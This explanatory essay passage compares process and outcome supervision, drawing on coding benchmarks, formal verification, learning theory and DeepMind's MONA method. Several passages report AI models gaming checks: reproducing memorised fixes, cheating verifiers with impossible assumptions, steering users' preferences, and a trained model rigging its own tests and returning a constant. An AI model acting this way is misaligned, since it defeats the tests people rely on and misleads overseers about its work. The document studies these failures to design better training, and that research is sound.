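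A model can still pass an unfair test if it remembers the answer. One test required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 connected the parameter with a later release of the software. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some problems. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro.

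It later withdrew that recommendation as well. In eight months, the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated them and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In a separate review, five engineers examined each suspicious task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

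Some of these tasks have tests that cover too little and pass incomplete fixes, the same fault that let `constant` through. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agent review did so in 4.1%. The true share may be higher, since nothing visibly goes wrong when a bad program passes.

A forum post, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, describes another audit of the full set and estimates that 15–24% of tasks are unsolvable. That count leaves out lenient tests, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models had copied fixes from the projects' histories. A copied fix passes the same tests as an original one, so telling them apart requires looking at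 how the model worked.

### What maintainers would accept

Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, which evaluates AI systems. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They said they would not merge roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests into their projects.

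That figure allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency. METR also gave them 47 original human changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scored 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the tests' scores, compared with 35 points without it.

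The maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which better tests could have caught. They rejected others for code quality, for example because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, and running the program would never reveal that. Most of the improvement between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what models can do, because each model had one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, could not respond to comments. Maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks. Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study, and later ones may do better. Some developers now measure something closer to a maintainer's verdict. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists a merge-readiness score, FrontierCode v1.1, among the results reported for OpenAI's GPT-6 models.

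Faults can also appear after a merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) compared 6,774 merged pull requests by AI agents with human ones in the same projects. The odds that a merge later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents, so if 10 in 100 human merges needed one, about 15 in 100 agent merges would. Merges that later needed fixing looked almost the same as the others when they were merged, so closer reading might not have caught many of them.

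*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes by agents that were meant to improve software performance. Of the 30 merged changes it measured, 18 delivered the improvement, and 9 had no significant effect or made things worse. For 17 of 28 fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old code, so passing them was no evidence that the fix worked.

Coding agents often write tests that check very little. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) found that 80.2% of 86,156 changes to test files by coding agents contained weak explicit checks or none. A test that calls `constant` without checking the result will pass as long as the function doesn't crash. Pull requests with strong checks had 1.28 times the odds of being merged, after adjusting for size, language and other factors. If the developer's task is "pass the tests" and an agent writes both the program and the tests, the outcome label may contain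 almost no information.

### Running the drafts

A proof must be complete to pass Lean's check, but a programmer can run a draft at any time. In December 2024, researchers proposed using this to combine process and outcome supervision in a method called Outcome-Refining Process Supervision. The later version is *Reasoning Through Execution* by Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025). In their paper, "supervision" means feedback that guides a search for a good program, and the method doesn't train the model.

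The search proceeds in rounds:

1. The model writes several candidates, each made up of some reasoning and a complete program.
2. The computer runs every program on unit tests and measures whether it is correct, how long it takes and how complicated its code is. These measurements make up the outcome reward.
3. The same model reads the reasoning and the test results, writes a critique and gives a process reward.
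4. The search keeps the candidates with the highest weighted average of the two rewards, and the model tries to improve them in the next round.

A step here is a whole draft. If the tests were the top two rows of the fraction table, a draft like `constant` would pass one and fail the other. The model would then have evidence that returning a fixed number doesn't work before it wrote the next draft. Yu and colleagues hoped that this would lead models to change their approach instead of repairing small errors. For instance, a slow sorting program can pass every test, so an ordinary pass-or-fail reward gives the model no reason to replace it.

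They report that the method raised the share of problems solved by 26.9% on average, across five models and three benchmarks, and cut running time by 42.2%. The table shows results for Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B, a small model, on 162 competition-style problems.

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Reason, then write one program | 40.1% |
| Write many programs and pick the best by tests | 53.1% |
| Full method | 59.9% |
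| Full method without running the drafts | 43.8% |
| Full method without reasoning | 55.6% |
| Scoring lines of reasoning instead of whole drafts | 38.3% at best |
| Full method, using the benchmark's own tests | 77.8% |

In every row but the last, the methods that run code use tests that the model wrote. The 77.8% is less impressive than it looks because the search could optimize directly for the benchmark's tests.

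Yu and colleagues conclude that feedback on whole drafts is better than feedback on lines, because a judge of one line sees only an unfinished thought. But the line-by-line version also lacked the results of running the code, and removing those results from the full method lowered its score by 16 points. Much of the difference may therefore come from running the code rather than from the size of the step. Yu and colleagues also trained reward models on steps, which did worse than the full method on the same budget of model calls. However, the human-checked set had only 836 steps, while Lightman and colleagues used 800,000 labels.

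The method's weights are supposed to make it adjustable from pure outcome supervision to pure process supervision. But the critic reads the test results before scoring the steps, so even with all the weight on the process reward, the score depends partly on outcomes.

Later work has put execution feedback into training. *SciWalker* (2026) divides a scientific programming problem into parts, each with its own tests. The model receives a reward of 1 for a part if all its tests pass and 0 otherwise, and rewards for later parts don't count towards earlier ones. An early part that passes weak tests therefore keeps its full reward even if it makes a later part fail. *ExecVerify* (2026) first trains a model to predict what happens inside a program as it runs, with rewards for checkable intermediate steps and for the final output. It then rewards the model for the share of tests its own programs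 pass.

Rewarding the share of tests passed splits the outcome into separate tests, so a program can earn partial credit without making progress towards a solution. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) contrasts this with the usual reward, which is 1 only if every test passes. With the top two rows as tests, `constant` would earn 0 under the usual rule and 0.5 under the pass rate, although it contains no step towards the formula.

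Researchers can also label individual lines without running a whole solution. *RM -RF* (2026) describes a method that changes lines of a program, compiles the altered versions and uses the results as labels to train a process reward model. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends basing rewards on execution wherever possible and adding process rewards only as a supplement that agrees with the final tests. This approach depends on the quality of the tests. If a test requires the name `get_annotation`, for example, a process reward that agrees with it will also teach the model to guess names.

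### Putting the reasoning into the program

A proof about a program can cover every input, including those nobody thought to test. In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare published rules for such proofs. His basic statement, written {P} C {Q}, means that if the precondition P is true before the program C runs, and C finishes, then the postcondition Q is true afterwards. For `formula`, P could be that k, d, p and q are positive whole numbers with pk ≠ q, and Q could be that x/(kx − d) = p/q. Proving this takes only the algebra above, if we ignore rounding when the computer divides.

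Loops are harder because the number of repetitions varies with the input. Hoare's solution was the loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after each pass. The invariant is therefore still true when the loop stops, however many passes that took.

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier for conditions like these. The following Dafny program looks for the numerator by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on:

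```dafny
method Numerator(k: int, d: int, p: int, q: int, ghost s: int)
    returns (x: int)
  requires s >= 1 && q*s == p*(k*s - d)
  ensures q*x == p*(k*x - d)
{
  x := 1;
  while q*x != p*(k*x - d)
    invariant x <= s
    decreases s - x
  {
    x := x + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that some positive whole number s solves the equation. The word `ghost` marks s as a value that exists only for the proof, so the program can't return it. The `ensures` line is the postcondition, which is line 3 of the fraction trace with letters in place of the numbers.

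The invariant is that x never exceeds s. It is true at the start, because x is 1. While the loop is running, x hasn't solved the equation, so x is still less than s and adding 1 can't take it past s. The loop ends because the gap between x and s, given in the `decreases` line, shrinks on every pass and can't go below zero. When the loop stops, the equation holds. For the original numbers, this takes thirteen passes.

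If the writer deleted the `invariant` and `decreases` lines, the computer would carry out the same steps and return the same 14, but Dafny would reject the program because nothing would show that the loop ends. Those two lines are reasoning about the program, and the task description makes them part of the artifact. If the writer instead changed `x + 1` to `x + 2`, the program would skip 14 and run forever. Dafny would be unable to show that the invariant still holds after a pass through the loop, so its error would point to the loop, much as Lean marks the tactic that fails.

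Some tasks require only this reasoning. DafnyBench gives a model a finished program without its invariants and other hints, and the model has to restore enough of them for the verifier to accept the program. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the best single model's success rate rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% in a later one.

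### How well models write verified code

Writing the program and the proof together is harder. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave models a specification and asked for both. The models succeeded on 82.2% of the tasks in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus (a verifier for Rust), and 26.8% in Lean. Zhao, Yang and colleagues argue in *AlgoVeri* (2026) that easy tasks inflated such figures. They wrote matching specifications in all three systems for 77 textbook algorithms and let models revise their work in response to error messages. A language model then judged whether each accepted program used the algorithm the task asked for.

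| Model | Measure | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Flash | Verifier accepted | 55.8% | 26.0% | 9.1% |
| | Also the right algorithm | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Verifier accepted | 49.4% | 14.3% | 23.4% |
| | Also the right algorithm | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

Some of the programs in the gap cheated, for example by telling the verifier to assume something impossible. Others contained valid proofs, but for a simpler algorithm than the one the task named. A basic sorting method and a much faster one satisfy the same specification, since both return the list in order, so a verifier accepts either. The simpler program succeeds if the task is to meet the specification, and fails only if the description also makes the method part of the outcome.

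Scores have risen quickly. *P³* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 39.0% of the same 77 problems in Lean with ordinary tools, and 48.1% with a method that plans the program and its proof together. Some programs written for such benchmarks met the specification but would take impractically long to run. On *Vero* (2026), which asks for collections of connected files, the best system fully solved 27 of 43 tasks. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports Lean proofs of every theorem in another benchmark, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. Its researchers don't yet know how well the method would work on customers' software, for which people have to write the specifications from scratch.

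Mistakes in specifications are common even in benchmarks. Verina is a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean, on which the best model originally proved only 4.9% of the statements (Ye et al., 2026, *VERINA*). The company Harmonic later claimed 96.8% for its system Aristotle, counting 160 statements proved and 23 disproved (Shanker, 2025, *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*). Each disproved statement was that a given program met a given specification, and Aristotle found an input for which it didn't. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* notes that either the program or the specification could be at fault.

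A specification that is too weak is harder to discover, because the proof succeeds. Zhao and colleagues looked for such weaknesses by removing one clause at a time from some of their specifications and checking what the remaining clauses would allow. A specification for sorting must require that the result is in order and contains the same items as the input. Without the clause about the items, `constant`, which ignores its input and always returns 1, 2, 3, meets the specification and has a valid proof.

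## When does the outcome label already contain the step labels?

If Lean accepts the four-line numerator proof, every line is valid, so the outcome label already contains the step labels. By contrast, an answer of 14 can match the answer key even if the lines above it are wrong.

### Four conditions for collapse

Collapse requires four things:

1. The artifact contains every step that matters.
2. The checker accepts only if every step is valid.
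3. Everyone divides the work into the same steps.
4. The checker accepted this particular artifact.

A proof with ten steps, each either valid or invalid, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists of step labels. If the checker accepts the proof, only the list in which every step is valid remains. If the checker rejects it, the other 1,023 lists remain, so we know only that at least one step is invalid. We may not know even that, because a checker can reject a proof for other reasons, such as exceeding the 15-second limit in Kim and Yun's training.

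When an artifact breaks one of the other conditions, step labels can add information even after the artifact is accepted. The Lean proof of the numerator theorem leaves out the lines that turned the English sentence into an equation, and an answer key breaks the condition on the checker. The need for a shared division into steps is less obvious. Lean accepts both a four-line and a one-line proof of the numerator theorem, and every step in both is labeled "valid". But someone who knows only that Lean accepted a proof can't tell how many labels to write, and a model that earned a point per valid step would earn different totals for the two proofs.

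Collapse also covers only labels about validity. Lean's acceptance doesn't settle which steps deserve a "neutral" mark.

### Why annotators stop at the first error

Lightman and colleagues labeled solutions only up to the first incorrect step to keep the comparison between process and outcome supervision simple. For a correct solution, both indicate that every step is correct. For an incorrect solution, both reveal that there is a mistake, and process supervision also reveals where it is. Labeling later steps would have given process supervision an even larger information advantage.

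This reasoning holds only if a "correct" solution is one with no wrong steps. If solutions are graded against an answer key, process and outcome supervision can also differ on accepted solutions.

Their other reason was labeling effort. Without an answer key, a person has to read a solution until she finds a mistake or reaches the end. She does the same reading whether she then writes "fail" or "fail at line 5", so leaving out the location saves almost no work. Lightman and colleagues expect that problems in more complex domains will often lack answers that are easy to check. In those domains, experts who are asked only for a pass or fail will find the first mistake in a flawed solution but not record where it is.

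### Ten steps, measured in bits

Information theory gives a way to measure how much is thrown away. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A question with a predictable answer carries less. If the answer is "yes" with probability p, it carries

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

Suppose that each step of a ten-step proof is wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and that the checker accepts a proof if and only if every step is correct. The checker then accepts with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349, so the outcome label carries h(0.349) = 0.349 × 1.520 + 0.651 × 0.619 = 0.93 bits.

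A reader can find the first-error label by checking the steps in order and stopping at the first mistake. Each check provides h(0.1) = 0.469 bits on average. She always checks step 1, reaches step 2 with probability 0.9, step 3 with probability 0.81, and so on, so she makes an average of 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹ = (1 − 0.9¹⁰)/0.1 = 6.51 checks. The label therefore carries 6.51 × 0.469 = 3.05 bits.

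The difference is 2.12 bits, and all of it comes from rejected proofs. When the checker accepts a proof, "no error" only repeats the outcome label. Rejected proofs make up 65.1% of the total, so the location of the first error carries 2.12/0.651 = 3.26 bits per rejected proof. That is slightly less than the log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits it would carry if all ten locations were equally likely, because the first error is more likely to come early.

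Labels on all ten steps would carry 10 × 0.469 = 4.69 bits. The remaining 1.64 bits come from the steps after the first error, which the reader would have to read on to check.

The table repeats the calculation for a better solver and a much worse one.

| Chance that each step is wrong | Proofs accepted | Outcome label | First-error label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90.4% | 0.45 bits | 0.77 bits | 0.32 bits |
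| 0.1 | 34.9% | 0.93 bits | 3.05 bits | 2.12 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 2.00 bits | 1.99 bits |

As the solver improves, the difference shrinks because there are fewer rejected proofs to locate errors in, though the location still provides about 3.3 bits for each rejected proof. At the other extreme, when the solver almost always fails, the outcome label provides almost no information because the rejection is predictable. A model that fails all its attempts at a hard theorem is roughly in this position.

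How much a step label adds to the outcome label also depends on how the work is divided into steps. If a labeller groups the ten steps into two blocks of five and names only the first bad block, her label carries 1.55 bits, 0.62 more than the outcome label. With a single block of ten, the difference is zero, as it was when `linarith` proved the numerator theorem in one line.

These figures are for someone who knows only the error rates. A mathematician with the proof in front of her could work out every label herself, so she would learn nothing from being given them. A model in training is somewhere between the two. Real errors also aren't independent, since some proofs are harder than others and one mistake often causes another.

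### When an extra signal is worth paying for

Economists have studied a similar problem with employees. In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), Bengt Holmström considered an employer who can't see how hard a worker tries and sees only a result that depends partly on luck. Paying for results gives the worker a reason to try, but it also makes her pay depend on luck. If she dislikes risk, the employer has to pay her extra for accepting it. Holmström asked when it would help to also base her pay on another signal, such as a supervisor's report.

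His answer was that the signal helps only if the result is not a sufficient statistic for the two together. A sufficient statistic contains everything the data can reveal about some unknown quantity, which in this case is the worker's effort. Write x for the result, y for the further signal and a for effort. The result is sufficient if the probability of seeing x and y splits into two factors,

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · k(x, a),

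so that effort affects only the factor without y. The employer should then ignore the signal even if it is free. If the result is not sufficient, a free signal improves the contract, and one that costs money is worth buying if the improvement exceeds the cost.

When an accepted proof meets the conditions for collapse, the outcome label determines every step label, so paying an annotator to write the step labels would be a waste.

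When a proof is rejected, the location of the first error can be evidence of how careful the solver was. Suppose a careful solver gets each step wrong with probability 0.01 and a careless one with probability 0.1. In rejected ten-step proofs, the first error is at step 1 10.5% of the time for the careful solver and 15.4% for the careless one. At step 10, the figures are 9.6% and 5.9%. The location is therefore weak evidence of care, and Holmström's employer would use it. Now suppose every failed proof had one wrong step, equally likely to be any of the ten however hard the solver tried. The location would then carry 3.32 bits of information, but none about effort, so it would be useless for setting pay.

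The signal could still be very useful for training. Holmström's worker knows how to do the job and needs a reason to do it well, while a model in training also has to find out what to change. Training on average reward also involves no dislike of risk, so the employer's reason for wanting the signal doesn't carry over directly. Instead, luck slows learning, because the model needs more attempts to average it out.

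### Estimating step rewards from many outcomes

A learner with thousands of traces can compare them as well as use each outcome label on its own. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines outcome supervision so that the learner sees every step of every trace but no verdicts on the steps. The learner can then judge a step only by comparing the outcomes of traces that contain it with the outcomes of traces that don't. The paper also defines partial supervision, which labels every k-th step and so falls between outcome and process supervision.

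Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that such comparisons can be enough. Their learner has a fixed collection of traces that some earlier policy produced. Under process supervision, each step comes with its reward. Under outcome supervision, each trace comes only with the total

R = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_H, a_H),

where s is the state at each step, a is the action and H is the number of steps. The learner also has a set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. It picks the candidate whose totals come closest to the observed totals, measured by the sum of squared differences, and then fills in the missing step rewards.

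Suppose a step earns the same reward wherever it appears, and there are three kinds of step, A, B and C. A trace with A and B totals 0.5, one with B and C totals 0.3, and one with A and C totals 0.4. The only step rewards that fit these totals are 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for C.

The main theorem bounds the error when the learner uses its estimated rewards to predict the average total of a new policy. With high probability, the error is at most a constant times

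H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|𝓡|/δ) / N),

where N is the number of traces, |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. Four times as many traces halve the bound. If the traces become twice as long, the learner needs eight times as many to keep the bound where it was.

C measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a state to how often the old policy did. If the new policy relies on steps that the old one almost never took, C is very large and the stored traces contain little information about the new policy.

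Jia and colleagues conclude that, when the data has good coverage, outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, apart from factors polynomial in the number of steps. They suggest that any gap in experiments probably comes from the algorithms. Their theorem covers only stored data, and they leave learning from fresh attempts to future work.

Good coverage is hard to achieve with language models. Suppose the old policy made the good move 45% of the time at each of ten steps, and the new one makes it 90% of the time. If the state doesn't record earlier moves, C is 2. If the state is all the text so far, the last state contains the whole trace, and the new policy produces the perfect trace 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as often as the old one. The bound then requires 512 times as much data. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that in this setting, coverage of steps becomes coverage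 of whole traces. Learning from step rewards depends on the same coverage, so the two kinds of supervision may still be comparable, but neither has a useful guarantee.

The estimated rewards can also be wrong for individual steps, so they aren't reliable as step labels. If the learner adds 0.1 to the reward of every opening step and subtracts 0.1 from every closing step, all the totals stay the same. The theorem guarantees good predictions for whole policies, and errors on individual steps can cancel without affecting those predictions.

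### A final-answer check is not a sum

The theorem depends on the outcome being the sum of the step rewards. An exam that gives a mark for each correct line and reports the total works this way, but an answer key doesn't. Suppose each valid line of the fraction problem earned one seventh of a mark:

| Trace | Invalid lines | Sum of line marks | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, ends in 14 | None | 1 | 1 |
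| One sign error, ends in −14 | 5 | 6/7 | 0 |
| Two sign errors, ends in 14 | 5 and 7 | 5/7 | 1 |

The trace with the most errors gets full marks under the answer key. Changing the weight of each line doesn't help. If the lost sign at line 5 lowers the total from 1 to 0, the further mistake at line 7 has to raise it back to 1.

The step rewards add up to the answer key's score if writing x = 14 at the end earns 1 and everything before it earns 0. This is the only way to match the key in Jia and colleagues' setup, where rewards can't be negative. Any earlier line could still lead to a wrong answer, whose rewards must total 0, so no earlier line can earn anything. Even if the learner estimates these rewards perfectly, it gives line 5 a 0 whether or not the solver lost the minus sign.

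A verdict on the whole proof isn't a sum of line marks either, because a proof with two wrong steps scores 0, the same as a proof with one. The flag described earlier turns the verdict into a sum, but only by putting the whole reward on the last line again.

### Restarting from the middle

Trainers who can run the solver, rather than only study stored traces, can also get step scores from outcomes by restarting it many times from a chosen line and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Suppose it succeeds 80% of the time from line 4, 10% from line 5, which loses the minus sign, and 10% from line 6. Line 7 writes x = 14, which makes success certain. Scoring each line by the change in the chance of success gives −0.7 for line 5, 0 for line 6 and +0.9 for line 7.

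The changes add up to 0.2, the same total as for the correct trace over the same lines, where the chance of success rises from 80% to 100%. Jia and colleagues prove that a policy that maximises the changes also maximises the outcome, because the changes always add up to the outcome minus the starting chance of success. They also show that rewarding each step by the chance of success itself can go badly wrong, because this favours positions from which the old policy did well, even when a better policy would succeed more often from other positions.

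But line 7 is an invalid inference, and it gets the highest score in the trace. These scores measure how much a step helps produce an accepted answer, not whether the step is correct.

### Learning to find errors from pass-or-fail labels

A model that can already follow an argument may not need anyone to recover the step labels for it. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge other models' solutions. Each model wrote out its reasoning, a verdict on each step and a verdict on the whole solution. Its reward was 1 if the overall verdict was right and 0 otherwise, so training didn't check its verdicts on the steps.

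Those verdicts still improved on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. A four-billion-parameter model's score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 after training on about 3,200 solutions with outcome labels. Another version of the same model rose from 63.8 to 77.7. On tasks where an AI agent uses tools, the first model's accuracy at finding the first error rose less, from 43.7% to 49.1%.

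Fan and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They show that the model's reasoning must contain at least

H(D | R) − h(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

bits of information about the step labels. D is the true outcome, Y is the list of true step labels, R is what the model has grasped before it starts reasoning, and Pₑ is how often its final verdict is wrong. The opening term is how uncertain the outcome is before the reasoning. The last is how uncertain it would remain if the model knew every step label. That term is small in mathematics, where the steps more or less settle the outcome, and larger in tasks where they don't, and Fan and colleagues expect less improvement there.

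The bound is true but doesn't guarantee much. In the ten-step example, with R containing only the error rates, the first term is 0.93 and the last is 0. If the model's verdict is wrong 5% of the time, the bound is 0.93 − 0.29 = 0.65 bits, out of 4.69 bits in the full list of step labels. It can never exceed one bit, because the outcome is binary, and reasoning that contained only the words "some step is wrong" could satisfy it. So the theorem doesn't explain why the model got better at locating the error.

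More likely, the model could already check steps to some extent, and training strengthened this habit because it helped the model get the outcome right. In that case, the model located the error through its own reading of the solution, since the label on a rejected solution doesn't include the location. This is useful for anyone who wants step checking without collecting step labels, but it depends on the model already being able to follow the steps, so it might not hold for work the model understands less well.

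### Learning from worked examples

Some theories about "process" feedback concern demonstrations rather than verdicts. In *CoT Information*, Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) study a learner that sees problems with correct answers and, in one condition, also the correct chain of thought (CoT), meaning the written working. The learner tries to identify the rule that produced them and is tested only on its answers.

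The central quantity is the CoT information, I(ε). Take every candidate rule whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of problems. For each, find the probability that it matches the true rule on both answer and working for a random problem, and take minus the natural logarithm. I(ε) is the smallest of these numbers, so it measures how easily worked examples expose the bad rule that is hardest to detect. With |H| candidate rules, the learner reaches error ε with probability 1 − δ after at most

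(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / I(ε)

examples. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, and the learner wants an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence. With answers alone, it needs about 990 examples. If every bad rule gives different working or a different answer on at least half of the problems, I(ε) is at least ln 2, and 15 examples are enough. Altabaa and colleagues also prove a lower bound that depends on I(ε), so the quantity isn't just a by-product of their method of proof.

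A similar collapse happens in this theory when the working follows from the problem and the answer in the same way under every candidate rule. Two rules that agree on an answer then also agree on the working, so the working adds no information beyond the answer. For example, the line "the answer is 14" adds nothing to the answer 14.

Seeing the working never makes the task harder in principle when one of the candidate rules really did produce the data, but it can when none of them did. Altabaa and colleagues describe a set of rules that can match all the answers but none of the working. A learner that tries to match both can't choose between the rules because they all fit equally badly, while a learner that ignores the working can still learn to match the answers. A verdict on the learner's own step wouldn't cause this problem, since the learner doesn't have to imitate anyone.

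Guo (2026) makes a stronger claim about verdicts in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong. Guo claims that learning to tell good chains of reasoning from bad ones takes about n/ln n times as many examples with final answers as with step labels, where n is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that would be about 6.7 times as many.

The bounds printed in the thesis don't support this ratio. With T examples, the error from step labels is at most d·n·ln(T/n)/T and the error from answers is at least d·n·ln(T)/T, where n is the number of steps and d measures the complexity of the problem. For 20 steps and a million examples, these differ by a factor of about 1.3. The appendix gives a fuller proof for a different ratio, but its bounds don't establish that ratio either. Guo also reports an experiment on the MATH problems in which learning from answers took 4.8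 times as many examples to reach a 15% error rate. That is some evidence of a gap, but it doesn't show how the gap grows with the number of steps.

Guo's condition on the claim makes sense even without the proof. The gap is supposed to appear only if two solvers can reason differently and still give the same answers to every problem. If they can't, the reasoning can already be inferred from the answers, so step labels add little.

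### Five kinds of task

The table applies the conditions for collapse to the tasks covered so far. It leaves out whether the checker accepted the artifact, because that depends on the attempt. After a rejection, the location of the first error is new information in all five cases, but the work needed to find it varies a lot. Lean and Dafny report where a check failed with no extra work. A failed test shows which input went wrong but usually not which line caused the failure. In an informal proof, somebody has to find the mistake by reading.

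| Task | Does the artifact contain every step that matters? | Does acceptance mean every step is valid? | Is the division into steps settled? | What can step labels add after acceptance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | No, the working is outside it | No | Only by layout | Whether the working is sound |
| Informal proof | Yes, apart from steps the writer leaves out | Only if the grader makes no mistakes | No, readers can divide it differently | Errors and gaps the grader missed |
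| Lean proof | Yes, once the formal statement is given | Yes | Yes for a given file, but a writer can merge steps | Nothing about validity |
| Tested code | The code is there, but the reasoning behind it may not be | No, the tests cover only some inputs | No, a step can be a line or a whole draft | Faults on inputs that nobody tested |
| Verified code | Yes, once the specification is given | Yes, relative to the specification | Yes for a given file, but a writer can merge steps | Nothing about whether the code meets the specification |

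## Does it matter whether the judge looks before or after the output takes effect?

In all five kinds of task in that table, the checker reaches a verdict before anyone relies on the work. But for many other things people want from AI systems, such as a hiring decision or a software release, a judge can either assess the decision itself or wait and assess its effects.

Another way to draw the distinction is to call feedback process-based if it comes from inspecting an act, and outcome-based if it depends on what the act causes. On this reading, the number of labels doesn't matter. A single grade for a whole proof is process-based, because the grader only reads the proof. A separate score for every decision a manager made last year is outcome-based if each score is the profit from that decision.

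### An adviser judged in hindsight or in foresight

Ought's example is an AI system that advises a business on trades, product launches and hiring. In the outcome-based version, developers train it on business returns or other long-term measures, so it learns to make decisions that look good in hindsight. In the process-based version, it learns to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for examining each one thoroughly. A version in between imitates decisions that people chose in advance, but uses predictions of the long-term measures to pick among those that look about equally good.

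Both kinds of verdict can be wrong. A supervisor may approve a launch that flops, which the returns would reveal, and a sound decision can have poor returns because of bad luck. The more important difference is that the adviser's decisions affect the customers, staff and accounts on which reported returns depend. The adviser might learn, for example, to favour launches whose costs appear only after the measuring period ends. A supervisor who judged the launch beforehand might miss those costs too, but the launch can't change a verdict she has already given.

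### The tampering argument

An agent tampers when it corrupts the mechanism that supplies its feedback. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant that deals with the same users many times. If its reward is their total satisfaction, it may learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Suppose instead that users rate each action separately, and that this rating is the action's only reward. The assistant can still change what users want, which may raise the ratings of its later actions. But those ratings don't count towards the action that changed the users' preferences, so they don't lead training to favour it.

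Developers could instead keep measuring results and penalise tampering whenever someone finds it. Uesato and colleagues object that this works only for tampering people can detect, and it seems hard to establish that a system has shifted its users' tastes. Developers might fix the obvious cases and leave the subtle ones.

The argument requires more than a label on every step. As Uesato and colleagues point out, a person who labels steps may be judging the steps themselves or deferring to how they turned out. For example, a reviewer who marks each of a manager's decisions "good" or "bad" after looking up the sales figures is giving step-by-step feedback on outcomes. The restarting method in the previous section does this automatically.

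Later rewards must also not count towards earlier acts. Ordinary reinforcement learning breaks this condition even when every step has its own label, because it trains each act on all the rewards that follow it.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the argument into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an act at step i with

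rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, a number no greater than 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA credits the act only with

rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the act will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without observing what the act leads to. The optimisation is short-sighted, so any planning that training rewards has to come from the overseer's foresight.

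In one of their test environments, a language model solved simple programming problems in two steps, first writing ten tests and then writing a program. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness but ignored how well they covered the problem. The reward for the program was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, less a penalty for length. The researchers trained one set of models with ordinary reinforcement learning and another with MONA, using the same rewards.

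The table shows the incentive with invented scores and leaves out the length penalty. As in the experiment, the reward for the tests counts a tenth as much as the reward for the program.

| Tests the model writes | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | Credit for writing the tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
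| One easy test, ten times | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests because the program can pass them more easily. MONA gives no incentive to prefer them, even though the overseer has noticed nothing wrong and scores both sets alike.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model was asked to write a program that sorts a list. It wrote ten copies of a test in which the list was already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it settled on repeating one test and returning a constant, like `constant` in the fraction example. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten training runs of each kind, the ordinary models earned more reward, but the MONA models did better on well-made tests that neither had seen.

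The setting was artificial, since the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve, and each task had only two steps. But the comparison isolates the causal reading. Both sets of models received a separate reward for each step, so both had process supervision if step labels define it, yet only one set learned to rig its own tests.

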